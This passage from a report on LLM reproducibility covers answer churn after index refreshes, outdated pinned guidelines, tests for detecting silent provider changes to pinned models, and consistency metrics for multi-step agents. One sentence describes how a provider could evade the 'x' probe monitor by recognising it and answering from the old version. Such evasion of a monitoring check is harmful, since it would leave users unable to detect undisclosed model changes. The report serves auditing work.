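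The researchers had not fixed every input and setting. The workflow reloaded the web pages for each request, and some pages contained a session code that went into the prompt. In the main evaluation, the temperature and seed stayed at the provider's defaults, and the provider has since retired the model's name. Some of the variation between the five runs may therefore come from the sources or the service. The researchers recommend reporting a measured range of consistency together with the model, the provider and the date of retrieval.

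None of these measures recognises a paraphrase. Comparing the embeddings of two answers can, but it handles negation badly. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and two embeddings are usually compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) reports that one embedding model scored "History of diabetes" against "No history of diabetes" at 0.97, higher than "Stage II cancer" against "Stage 2 cancer" at 0.92. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding "very well" to a long sentence about grants gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, and negating it gave 0.98. A hospital that raised an alarm only when similarity fell below 0.95 could therefore miss a change from "give with warfarin" to "do not give with warfarin".

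A model judge, a language model that decides whether two answers say the same thing, does better. Kim and colleagues' judge agreed with two human annotators on 93% to 95% of 100 pairs. But the judge also adds variation. When they ran it five times on each of 100 cases, its verdicts differed on six. For the lung cancer questions, two expert reviewers decided whether all five answers would lead a patient to the same understanding. Their review is much closer to what the hospital cares about, but it is far too slow to do every week for 200 questions.

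### One question before and after a refresh

Suppose the hospital has refreshed its index, and staff want to know whether this changed the answer to the paracetamol question. Before the refresh, the assistant gave answer A (2 grams, which is correct) in 90% of runs and answer B (3 grams) in 10%. Afterwards, it gives A in 80% and B in 20%.

| Pair of runs | Same answer | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
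| Old and old | 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% | 18% |
| New and new | 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% | 32% |
| Old and new | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% | 26% |

A run of the old version and a run of the new version disagree 26% of the time. Two runs of the same version disagree 18% of the time for one version and 32% for the other, an average of 25%. The refresh therefore accounts for only one percentage point of the 26% disagreement.

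Staff who ran the question once before and once after would have a 74% chance of seeing the same answer and concluding that nothing had happened. They would have an 18% chance of seeing A turn into B, and an 8% chance of seeing B turn into A, which would look as if the refresh had fixed a mistake. Asking more questions doesn't solve the problem. With 400 such questions, one run of each version would show about 104 changed answers, but two runs of the same version would show about 100, averaged over the old version and the new.

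The remedy is to run each version at least twice and subtract. Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, call the result excess answer churn:

$$D = \text{average agreement within versions} - \text{agreement across versions}$$

Here that is 75% − 74%, or 1 point. When answers either match or don't, *D* also equals half the sum of the squared changes in each answer's probability, which here is ½(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.01. Because the changes are squared, a question that moves completely from one answer to another contributes 100 points, while one that moves by 10 percentage points contributes only 1.

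The wrong dose is now twice as common at the hospital, but a 1-point excess makes the change look negligible. Where the staff know the right answer, they should count errors directly. This takes far more than two runs: to have a four-in-five chance of telling a 10% error rate from a 20% one on a single question, they'd need about 200 runs of each version. Excess churn is better suited to finding answers that have changed a lot, especially where nobody has written down the right one.

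### An audit of a growing index

Ning and Li applied this method to a system that searches web pages to answer general-knowledge questions. The collection of pages came in seven parts. The system searched one part, then three, then all seven, and passed the eight best documents to DeepSeek's V4-Flash model. Ning and Li kept the model's name, the prompt and the other settings they controlled the same.

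The main test used 400 questions from Natural Questions, a public collection of real search queries, and a smaller one used 200 from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. Ning and Li fixed the analysis plan in advance and picked the questions by a scrambled ordering of their identifiers to avoid favouring easy or difficult ones. The system answered each question twice at every index size. Both answers used the same stored documents, so any difference between them came from the model or its service. A model judge then grouped the answers by meaning without being shown which index they came from or which answer was correct.

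| One part of the collection against all seven | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, two runs on one index | 89.13% | 96.75% |
| Same meaning, one run on each index | 78.88% | 94.63% |
| Excess churn in meaning | 10.25 points | 2.12 points |
| Same text, two runs on one index | 25.25% | 64.50% |
| Same text, one run on each index | 18.81% | 61.50% |
| Excess churn in text | 6.44 points | 3.00 points |
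| Change in accuracy | −1.50 points | +1.25 points |

The rows on identical text show that a simple before-and-after comparison would have greatly overstated the effect of changing the index. On Natural Questions, 81% of the texts differed between the small index and the large one, but 75% differed even when the index was the same.

Accuracy gave almost no warning. It is the share of answers that match a reference answer, and on Natural Questions it fell by 1.5 points. Behind that figure, 46 of 800 before-and-after comparisons lost a match and 34 gained one, so the two nearly cancelled. Another 155 went from one answer that didn't match the reference to a different one that didn't match either, which can't affect accuracy at all. (Some of these may have been right, since a long answer can contain the reference without matching it.)

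For 40 of the 400 questions, both runs on the small index agreed and both runs on the large index agreed, but the answers from the two indexes differed in meaning. These questions account for nearly all of the 10.25 points. When the question was about Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, the model answered "Devastator" in both runs on the small index and "Executor" in both runs on the large one, and both are ships from the films. Other changes were improvements. For example, the model answered "UNKNOWN" in both runs on the small index and correctly named an actress in both runs on the large one.

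The hospital's own refreshes would probably have an effect smaller than 10 points. A revised guideline would replace a few passages, whereas Ning and Li's index grew from one part to seven, and its small and large versions shared on average only about one of their eight documents for a given question. The model was also more accurate without the web search. The audit covers only DeepSeek models, one search service and one order of adding documents, and the quiz questions moved a fifth as much as the search queries. But the effect isn't specific to one model or judge. The larger V4-Pro model showed 8.75 points of excess on 100 of the same questions, and an OpenAI judge agreed with the original judge on 95.7% of pairs in a sample.

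A hospital that ran its own deterministic server could do the audit with one run per version, because repeated runs would give identical outputs. A hospital using a rented model would need at least two runs, to measure how much the outputs vary when the version stays the same.

### Pinned sources go out of date

Pinning the model and its sources makes an answer traceable. If a nurse questions a dose from March, the pharmacy can open the passage that the model received and, if the records are complete, rerun the request. The drawback is that the passage may no longer be correct.

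Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had reversed, in medicine, law, software and platform policies. When a model answered a question correctly unaided, they added one document with the old advice and asked again. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. When four open models received a current document instead, they followed it in 97% to 100% of trials.

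When the outdated document carried a plain heading and no instruction, a Llama model dropped 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37%. When the prompt told them to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Hospitals have good reason to give instructions like this, since a model might otherwise override the guideline with something it recalls imperfectly. But a newer model, which may have been trained on the lower dose, will then still give the old one.

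Adding dates to the documents helped little. On 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to answer. Most answers did not change. When the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases. But a pinned guideline can't contain the date of its own replacement, so someone has to add it later.

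If staff add a new edition to the index without removing the old one, the search may return both. *VersionRAG* (2025) describes an ordinary search that, for a question about one version of the programming tool Node.js, returned passages from three versions that disagreed about whether a function was stable. The system may also fail to use a new fact. Kim and colleagues added passages that contradicted the original documents, and the system failed their test in 12% to 28% of cases, sometimes because it kept giving the old answer.

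Replacing the whole edition on fixed dates, and keeping the old documents and index in storage, seems the best compromise for the hospital. Urgent safety changes would have to be made between those dates. Before each switch, staff can compare the two editions and sort the reference questions by whether the relevant text has changed. Answers should stay the same if the text hasn't changed, which staff can check by measuring excess churn. The other answers should change, and a pharmacist has to check that the new ones are right. A single consistency score over all 200 questions would count every successful correction as a fault.

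Between switches, the reference set cannot detect outdated advice. The pharmacist took the required answers from the same edition that the assistant searches, so when a regulator lowers a dose, both are out of date and every check still passes.

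## Can a user detect that a provider has changed a pinned model?

The hospital keeps its guidelines in its own storage, so it can check that nobody has altered them. The model, however, runs on the provider's machines, and the hospital has only a version name. To find out whether that name still refers to the same model, the hospital has to send requests and compare the replies.

### What a version pin promises

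A pin commits the provider to keep one snapshot available under one name until a retirement date. OpenAI commits to at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires faster retirement. In October 2026 it gave three months' notice for its GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots, without stating a reason. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets the minimum at 60 days, down from six months in an earlier edition. Anthropic gave 61 days' notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2026. If a hospital takes six months to approve a model, it has to start testing the replacement before the notice arrives.

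Requests to a retired Claude model fail with an error, whereas Google has started redirecting requests for some older models to a newer one. According to Google's naming guide, a stable name points to one specific model, and stable models "usually don't change". But on 8 October 2026, eight weeks after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash under a stable name, Google deprecated it and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have also gone to 3.8 Flash since 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reprints Google's announcements. In June, Google's *Gemini deprecations* still defined a shutdown as turning the model off completely. For Google's separate cloud service, *model versions* describes an error as the typical response to a retired name.

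An error is much safer for the hospital than a reroute, because the assistant stops working and somebody calls the IT department. After a reroute, the assistant keeps answering from a model that the hospital never tested.

None of these policies covers what happens to a snapshot before it retires. The provider can change the filters that screen requests and replies, as well as the serving software, hardware and precision. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, say that a provider might also adjust a model to resist new jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safety training) or switch to a lighter model at busy times. Anthropic defines a "legacy" model as one that will no longer receive updates, which suggests that an active model can still receive them.

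Anthropic has left dates out of its model names since Claude Opus 4.6, so a customer can't tell from a name alone whether it refers to a snapshot or an alias. Researchers also leave out the dates. *Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, 2026) criticises a review of language models in mental health care for overlooking that "GPT-4" covered several snapshots that behaved differently.

### A test of whether two distributions are equal

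Replies vary from run to run, so one changed reply is weak evidence that the model has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the question as a standard two-sample test. The customer samples replies from a reference version and from the service being checked, then tests whether both sets come from the same distribution on the prompts that matter to them.

The reference for an open-weight model can be the published weights, run on the customer's own machine, but for a closed model it can only be the same service at an earlier date. The hospital therefore has to collect its reference replies around the time it approves the assistant, because it can't collect them later.

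Such a test has a false alarm rate, which the user sets in advance (often at 5%), and a power, which is the chance that it detects a real change. The three main approaches differ in what they compare.

Rerunning a benchmark is the oldest method, and Chen and colleagues used it on ChatGPT in 2023. A benchmark score measures something people care about, but getting one takes a lot of text. Chauvin and colleagues report that the DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Gao and colleagues object that such audits usually take the most probable token at every step, so they check only the model's top choice. They also object that short-answer questions resemble few of the tasks customers have.

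### Comparing sampled texts

Gao and colleagues compare whole replies without marking them right or wrong. They count the positions at which two replies have the same token, and combine the counts into a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y'_P)] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q, y'_Q)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_Q)]$$

Here *k* is the number of matching positions before rescaling, and each average is over pairs of replies to the same prompt. Suppose two March replies match at 20 of 50 positions on average, two June replies match at 22, and a March reply and a June reply match at 19. The distance is 20 + 22 − 2 × 19 = 4 positions. This is the same subtraction used for excess answer churn, but doubled and applied to tokens.

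To judge whether a distance of 4 is large, the researchers repeatedly draw both samples from the reference model and record the distances that arise by chance. They tried the test on five open models, using 25 prompts that asked for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage. With ten replies of up to 50 tokens per prompt, the median power was 77.4% against models stored at lower precision and models with a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It nearly always detected when a completely different model had replaced the original.

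In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 endpoints, an endpoint being one model offered by one company. All of them offered one of four Llama models, and the reference was Meta's published weights, at either full or 16-bit precision. Eleven endpoints failed. Every Perplexity endpoint was among them, and Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. When the prompt was a passage about a book of interviews on horror films, three printed samples from Perplexity all gave the same publisher and year, while three from the reference model varied. Perplexity's service was probably choosing tokens less randomly than the customer had asked it to. Only two of the nine companies disclosed any optimisation that would alter the replies. (Together AI, which passed every test, was co-founded by Liang. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results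 before publication.)

*Model Equality Testing* has since become a standard tool. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used it on resellers that claim to offer well-known models, and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" gave replies statistically different from OpenAI's. The paper also warns that passing the test doesn't prove that a reseller is serving the model it claims to, since the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

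### Tracking token probabilities

A sampled token shows only which option the software picked. Some services also return log probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Chauvin and colleagues send a prompt consisting of the letter "x", ask for a single token in reply, and record the log probabilities returned with it.

Batching makes the numbers fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so checking for exact equality would raise an alarm every time. The researchers instead collect *N* replies from each period, average the log probability of each token within each period, and compute

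$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where *n* is the number of different tokens seen and the two terms are the averages for token *i* in the two periods. If a token is missing from one reply's list, they fill in the lowest value on that list, since the true value can't be higher.

Suppose the hospital sends "x" four times in March and four times in June, and looks at two tokens.

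| Token | March | Mean | June | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It" | −0.50, −0.52, −0.49, −0.53 | −0.51 | −0.60, −0.63, −0.59, −0.62 | −0.61 |
| "Hi" | −1.20, −1.17, −1.21, −1.14 | −1.18 | −1.01, −0.98, −1.02, −0.99 | −1.00 |

The averages differ by 0.10 for "It" and 0.18 for "Hi", so *S* is 0.14.

A permutation test checks whether that could be chance. If nothing changed between March and June, the labels "March" and "June" are arbitrary, and shuffling them should often give an *S* just as large. There are 70 ways to divide eight replies into two groups of four, and only two give 0.14 or more: the real division and the same one with the labels swapped. The *p*-value is therefore 2/70, or 2.9%. This is below the usual 5% limit, so the hospital would conclude that something changed.

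With ten replies from each period there are 184,756 divisions, so the researchers try a random selection of them.

In this example, the probability of "It" fell from about 60% to 54%. The hospital needed four replies to detect the change, whereas using the sampled tokens alone would have required about 1,200 tokens from each period for an 80% chance of detecting it.

### How sensitive the methods are

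To compare the three approaches, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. They took five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and made 58 altered copies of each. They trained some copies further, on as little as one example, and changed the weights of others by deleting some or adding random noise. For the approach that reruns a benchmark, they used 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. For the one that compares sampled texts, they followed Gao and colleagues.

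Each method's score was its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher value to a changed model than to an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Sampled texts | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

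The intervals for log probabilities and algebra questions overlap, so log probabilities are only slightly better overall, if at all. Their advantage is clearer for very small changes. When the researchers deleted weights, log probabilities reliably revealed the loss of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions needed a loss of one in 16 and the sampled texts a loss of half. All three methods struggled with LoRA, a low-compute form of extra training that changes the weights much less.

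The low score for sampled texts is consistent with the 77.4% power that Gao and colleagues reported, because TinyChange consists largely of changes much smaller than the ones they tested. The benchmark may slightly overstate how well log probabilities work, because the researchers simulated other customers' traffic on one type of GPU. A commercial service that spreads requests over several types would produce more noise.

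The cost figures assume GPT-4.1's prices and one round of sampling an hour, so the $0.14 covers 8,760 one-letter requests over a year, and a test on ten replies from each period is complete only ten hours after a change. The low cost matters a great deal to someone monitoring hundreds of endpoints, but the hospital has only one model. At the same prices, a complete comparison of sampled texts costs about 33 cents, or $17 a year if staff run it weekly, and they could run it on drug questions.

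### Monitoring 189 commercial endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then sent "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. An hourly test at the 5% level would raise about 440 false alarms per endpoint per year, so they used a far stricter rule. They compared each set of 24 replies with the previous 24 and flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

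| Provider | Endpoints | Combined observation (years) | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 189 | 42.8 | 37 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were on open-weight models, partly because most of the endpoints served such models. But open endpoints also changed more often individually, about 1.1 times a year compared with 0.3 for closed ones, if we count OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure as the closed-model providers. The published weights of an open model stay fixed, but the companies that host it choose their own software and numerical precision, and apparently revise those choices fairly often.

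The absence of detected changes on OpenAI's endpoints is reassuring, within limits, for a hospital that has pinned an OpenAI snapshot. An *S* of 1.0 means token probabilities rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so the worked example's shift of 0.14 would not have been flagged. Finding no changes in 6.9 years of combined observation is also consistent with a large change on each endpoint about every two years. The company serving the model also matters. One of Azure's suspected changes was on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, while an OpenAI endpoint for a dated GPT-4o snapshot showed none over the same months.

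Nobody has confirmed any of the 37. The researchers wrote to some of the providers in June and July 2025 about changes they had suspected by then. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, the false alarm rate in the field study is unknown.

The method also needs the provider's cooperation. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025 OpenAI began refusing requests for fewer than 16 output tokens on GPT-4.1 models through that gateway, though not through its own interface. A provider that wanted to hide changes could also recognise prompts containing only "x" and answer them from the old version, but it would risk its reputation if anyone found out.

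### Prompts on which two answers are nearly tied

The follow-up paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), presents a method that does not need log probabilities. It uses prompts called border inputs, for which two tokens are nearly tied as the model's most likely first token.

At low temperature, a prompt whose top two tokens are tied is extremely sensitive to small changes in the model. Suppose the two tokens have exactly equal scores, and an update raises one of them by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities go from 50% each to 50.2% and 49.8%, a change that would take a very large number of replies to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, they become 99.995% and 0.005%, and a few replies are enough to show the change. If one token had led clearly before the update, it would still win afterward, and the replies would not show the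 change. The paper proves more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio of the best possible test goes to infinity when the top tokens are tied (for almost any direction of change in the weights) and to zero when they are not.

Exact ties between the most likely tokens should be almost impossible, but rounding creates many of them, and fluctuations from batching help reveal them. To find border inputs, the researchers send random one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep those that get more than one answer. They sample five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference. Each later check takes three replies per prompt and measures how far the shares of the different answers have moved from the reference.

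Testing five prompts produces far fewer false alarms than testing one. An unchanged model that is evenly split between two tokens will give the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time, so an alarm based on a single prompt would often be false. The chance that this happens on all five prompts is about one in a thousand.

On an expanded TinyChange with nine models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year. The best alternative that also needed only output text, a version of the test by Gao and colleagues run at temperature 0, reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year. Log probabilities still worked slightly better where available.

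The researchers found usable prompts on 78% of 131 inexpensive commercial endpoints. In a separate trial they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and saw eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog independently explains one of them. It records that on 29 January the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a larger model. Customers who still requested the old model got replies from the new one, just as Gemini customers did in October.

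The technique requires access to the first token that the model generates, and it failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning. Border inputs for one model are no more likely than chance to work on another, so the hospital would have to search for new ones after every upgrade, though this costs less than a cent on cheap models. The most serious limit is that the temperature has to be near zero. Anthropic dropped the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its interface, and older versions reject any non-default value for Claude 4.7 and later models. Google deprecated the setting in July 2026. If a model returns no log probabilities and accepts no temperature setting, a customer has to compare sampled texts or rerun a benchmark instead.

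The search would also fail on a deterministic server, because every prompt would get the same answer all three times. But the customer wouldn't need the search there, since a single different reply would show that something had changed.

### What an alarm means

All these tests detect a difference without identifying its cause. New weights, a new GPU type and a driver update can each shift the log probabilities, and Chauvin and colleagues do not try to tell them apart. They argue that any systematic change affects reproducibility and that providers should disclose it. That seems right for a researcher who wants to repeat an experiment, but a pharmacist mainly wants to know whether the doses are still correct.

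The statistical distance between two versions' outputs is a poor guide to how much their task performance differs. Gao and colleagues compared this distance with the difference in accuracy on a set of programming tasks and found only a moderate relationship, with an *R*² of 0.39. In several cases, two versions gave very different text but were about equally bad at the task. One change that Chauvin and colleagues flagged on a Chutes endpoint altered the tokens but left the probabilities the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text.

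A test can also miss an important change. Suppose the provider adds a safety filter that blocks questions about paracetamol overdose. The letter "x" would never trigger the filter, so its log probabilities would look normal while nurses in the emergency department got refusals. A provider could also shorten its replies at busy times without affecting the first token. Sampling replies to the hospital's own drug questions would reveal both changes.

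It makes sense for the hospital to use the cheap "x" test to decide when to run the expensive drug-question test. If the "x" test raises an alarm, staff rerun the 200 drug questions and a pharmacist reviews what changed. Chauvin and colleagues observed 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, which would mean about one extra run a year. Staff would still need to run the drug questions on the regular schedule to catch changes that the "x" test can't detect.

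Harada (2026), in *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare*, tries to measure a change in meaning directly. In each of the panel's 190 forced choices, the model has to imagine two things as solid blocks of the same size and choose the harder. The items include ten materials, from marshmallow to steel, and five concepts that come up in sensitive conversations with patients: life, kindness, silence, justice and death. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons, turns the choices into a scale on which marshmallow is 0 and steel is 100. On 25 March 2026, ChatGPT 5.4's choices gave death a score of 87, justice 76 and life 6. A hospital could repeat the panel after an update and see whether the concepts' scores had changed.

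The panel does not detect the small numerical shifts that show up in log probabilities. If the provider moved to a different type of GPU, the model would presumably still choose steel as harder than marshmallow. When Harada repeated 64 of the pairs, ChatGPT chose the same winner every time. In a smaller test, rewriting the instructions in a poetic style or in another language changed none of the choices. A more substantial rewrite reversed 3 of 36 choices.

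But the study took place in one session on an unchanged model, so it provides a baseline but no evidence that the panel detects drift. Harada acknowledges this, and also that the hardness of death is not a validated clinical measure. An earlier pilot on the same hardness scale put silence at 50 and kindness below life, while the main run put silence at 21 and kindness above life. Differences in the prompts or the list of items may explain this, but anyone who compared only the scores would have reported a large drift.

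Harada suggests replacing hardness with clinical scales such as urgency, which would suit the hospital much better. A panel could include questions about which of two patient messages needs an earlier callback, and doctors would agree on the correct order beforehand. A clinician could then judge a reversal without knowing any statistics.

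## How is consistency measured in an agent that takes many steps?

The hospital's assistant produces one answer, which staff can compare with another answer to the same question. The insurer's claims agent produces a decision and a record of every action it took. It might call five tools before it pays for a burst pipe, and each call depends on what the earlier ones returned. Two runs can therefore reach the same payment through different actions, or start with the same actions and end in different decisions.

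A repeat also takes more preparation. If the insurer submits the same burst-pipe claim to the live agent twice, the agent will already have paid it by the second run and may have a note about it in memory. For a true repeat, the insurer has to restore the claim file, the databases and the memory to their state before the first run.

Small differences between runs can grow, even at temperature 0. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs at that setting in which a coding agent had to add a feature to Django, a widely used web framework. The first 93 tokens of reasoning were the same in both runs. At the 94th, one run planned to "search for" a piece of code and the other to "check" the source. The first run then looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

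### Tools, order and arguments

Suppose the claims agent handles one burst pipe three times, from the same starting point, and pays each time.

| Run | Actions |
|---|---|
| A | Read policy, view photos, check earlier claims, look up prices, pay |
| B | Read policy, view photos, look up prices, check earlier claims, pay |
| C | Read policy, view photos, look up prices, pay |

Rabanser and colleagues compare the tools chosen in two runs by calculating the share of each run's actions that went to each tool. The score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of shares, so it is 1 when the shares are identical and 0 when the runs have no tool in common. Runs A and B score 1 because they use the same tools equally often, while runs A and C score 0.89.

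Comparing the order takes the same count of edits that Khatchadourian and Franco used for texts (the edit distance), with whole actions in place of characters:

$$\text{order similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer list}}$$

Turning A into B takes two edits, so their similarity is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Turning A into C takes one deletion, which gives 0.8. By this measure, C, which skipped the fraud check, is closer to A than B, which only swapped two look-ups. The formula gives every action the same weight, so the insurer would need a separate rule that flags any payment made without a check of earlier claims.

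Arguments are the details that an agent passes to a tool. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compares them step by step with the Jaccard index. For example, the payment tool might take a claim number, an account, an amount and a reference note. Two runs that differ only in the amount share three of five distinct values, so they score 0.6. They would also score 0.6 if only the wording of the note differed.

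For the final outcome, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and compute

$$\text{outcome consistency} = \text{average over all tasks of } (2s - 1)^2$$

where *s* is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. Their example is an airline agent that approves the same refund in three attempts out of five, which gives (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. With only two possible results, this is pairwise agreement rescaled so that an even split scores 0. Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures.

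They also score how steady the costs are. If three successful runs on one claim cost 10p, 10p and 40p, the standard deviation is 71% of the mean, and the score is *e* to the power −0.71, or 0.49.

### Succeeding every time

A customer with a valid claim cares whether the agent gets it right this time, and an insurer with thousands of such customers needs it right every time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it succeeds in all eight with probability

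$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

To get all eight right nine times in ten, it would need a success rate of about 98.7% per attempt.

The 43% figure holds only if every task is equally hard for the agent. An agent that always succeeded on nine tasks in ten and always failed on the tenth would also average 90%, but its pass^8 would be 90%. An average of 90% is therefore compatible with any pass^8 from 43% to 90%, and only repeated runs of each task can show an agent's actual pass^8.

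Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k from *n* attempts at a task, of which *c* succeeded, by asking what fraction of all possible groups of *k* attempts contains only successes:

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

If an agent succeeds in nine of ten attempts, 9 of the 45 possible groups of eight attempts contain no failure, so the estimated chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 20%. An agent with a true success rate of 90% has a 43% chance of doing so, but an estimate from only ten attempts can be far from the true value. Such an agent would succeed in all ten about a third of the time, which gives an estimate of 100%, and its estimates over many sets of ten average 43%.

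τ-bench itself simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a policy document and tools that read and change a database. At the end, software compares the database with the only correct final state, so an agent that takes an unusual route can still pass. But it can also pass after breaking a rule that leaves no trace in the database, such as asking the customer to confirm before a return.

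The best agent tested in 2024, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of completing the same task in all eight runs, was below 25%. If every task had been equally hard for the agent, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others. Part of the variation came from the simulated customer, who phrased the same request differently in each run.

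*SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^k by the single-attempt success rate to separate an agent's consistency from its ability. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task would score 0.43/0.9, or 0.48, over eight attempts.

Coding researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, rather than the chance that all *k* do. Bjarnason and colleagues measured both for DeepSWE-preview, an open coding model. It fixed 34.4% of bugs in a single attempt. At least one of five attempts succeeded on 52.9% of bugs, and all five did on 15.5%. The 52.9% figure is useful to a programmer who can run tests and keep an attempt that works, but an insurer has no such test for choosing among five different payments.

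### Nineteen tasks, ten runs each

Yagubyan tested whether agents that repeat a task choose the same tools, in the same order and with the same arguments. The 19 tasks were office work: four involved looking things up, four scheduling, three calculation, and four using several tools in a chain, while four were deliberately vague, such as a request for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings.

The agents had ten simulated tools for contacts, email, calendars, products, weather, arithmetic and notes. Each tool always returned the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the model. Each of six models attempted every task ten times at a temperature of 1.0, for a total of 1,140 runs.

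| Model | Order similarity | Argument consistency | Different tool sequences in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 3.3 |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.69 | |

The averages of 0.87 and 0.69 differ partly because an agent has far more freedom in choosing arguments than in choosing tools. It picks a tool from a list of ten, but it can word a search or an email in many ways, and the measure counts "Alice" and "alice" as different. Yagubyan suggests that training teaches models the right sequence of tools more firmly than the details, which is plausible but untested here.

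The way the measures work also widens the gap between order similarity and argument consistency. The argument measure pairs actions by step number. Suppose one run makes three calls and another makes the same three after an extra look-up. Order similarity is 0.75, but argument consistency can be 0 because the look-up shifts the later calls by one step, so the measure compares the wrong calls. Yagubyan acknowledges that the argument score mixes differences in order with differences in arguments.

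Vague instructions lowered argument consistency from 0.72 to 0.52. Fewer than 5% of final replies matched word for word, even among runs with identical tool sequences, so testers who compare only the wording of final replies would see differences almost every time.

Yagubyan then scored every run for correctness, and 77.1% passed. Runs were correct 90.2% of the time for combinations of model and task with an order similarity of at least 0.90, and 61.2% of the time for the rest. Argument consistency had no significant relationship with correctness, so Yagubyan calls variation in arguments "benign". Yagubyan proposes comparing the first two tool calls of each live run with a reference run, because 60% of the first differences occurred in those calls.

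This may not fully carry over to claims. A run had to use certain tools to count as correct, so skipping one made it both inconsistent and wrong by definition. The comparison is also between combinations of model and task, so it doesn't test whether the unusual run within one task is the one that fails. Even the hard tasks averaged only three tool calls, so runs had little opportunity to first differ after the second step.

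For the insurer, the riskiest part is treating differences in arguments as "benign". Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed runs of the GPT-4o agent on the shop tasks and found that 55% came from wrong arguments or wrong information given to the customer. Rewording an email to Alice does no harm, but in a claims system the amount paid is also an argument, and an agent could pay £900 in one run and £1,400 in another with the same sequence of tool calls.

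### What fixed tools leave out

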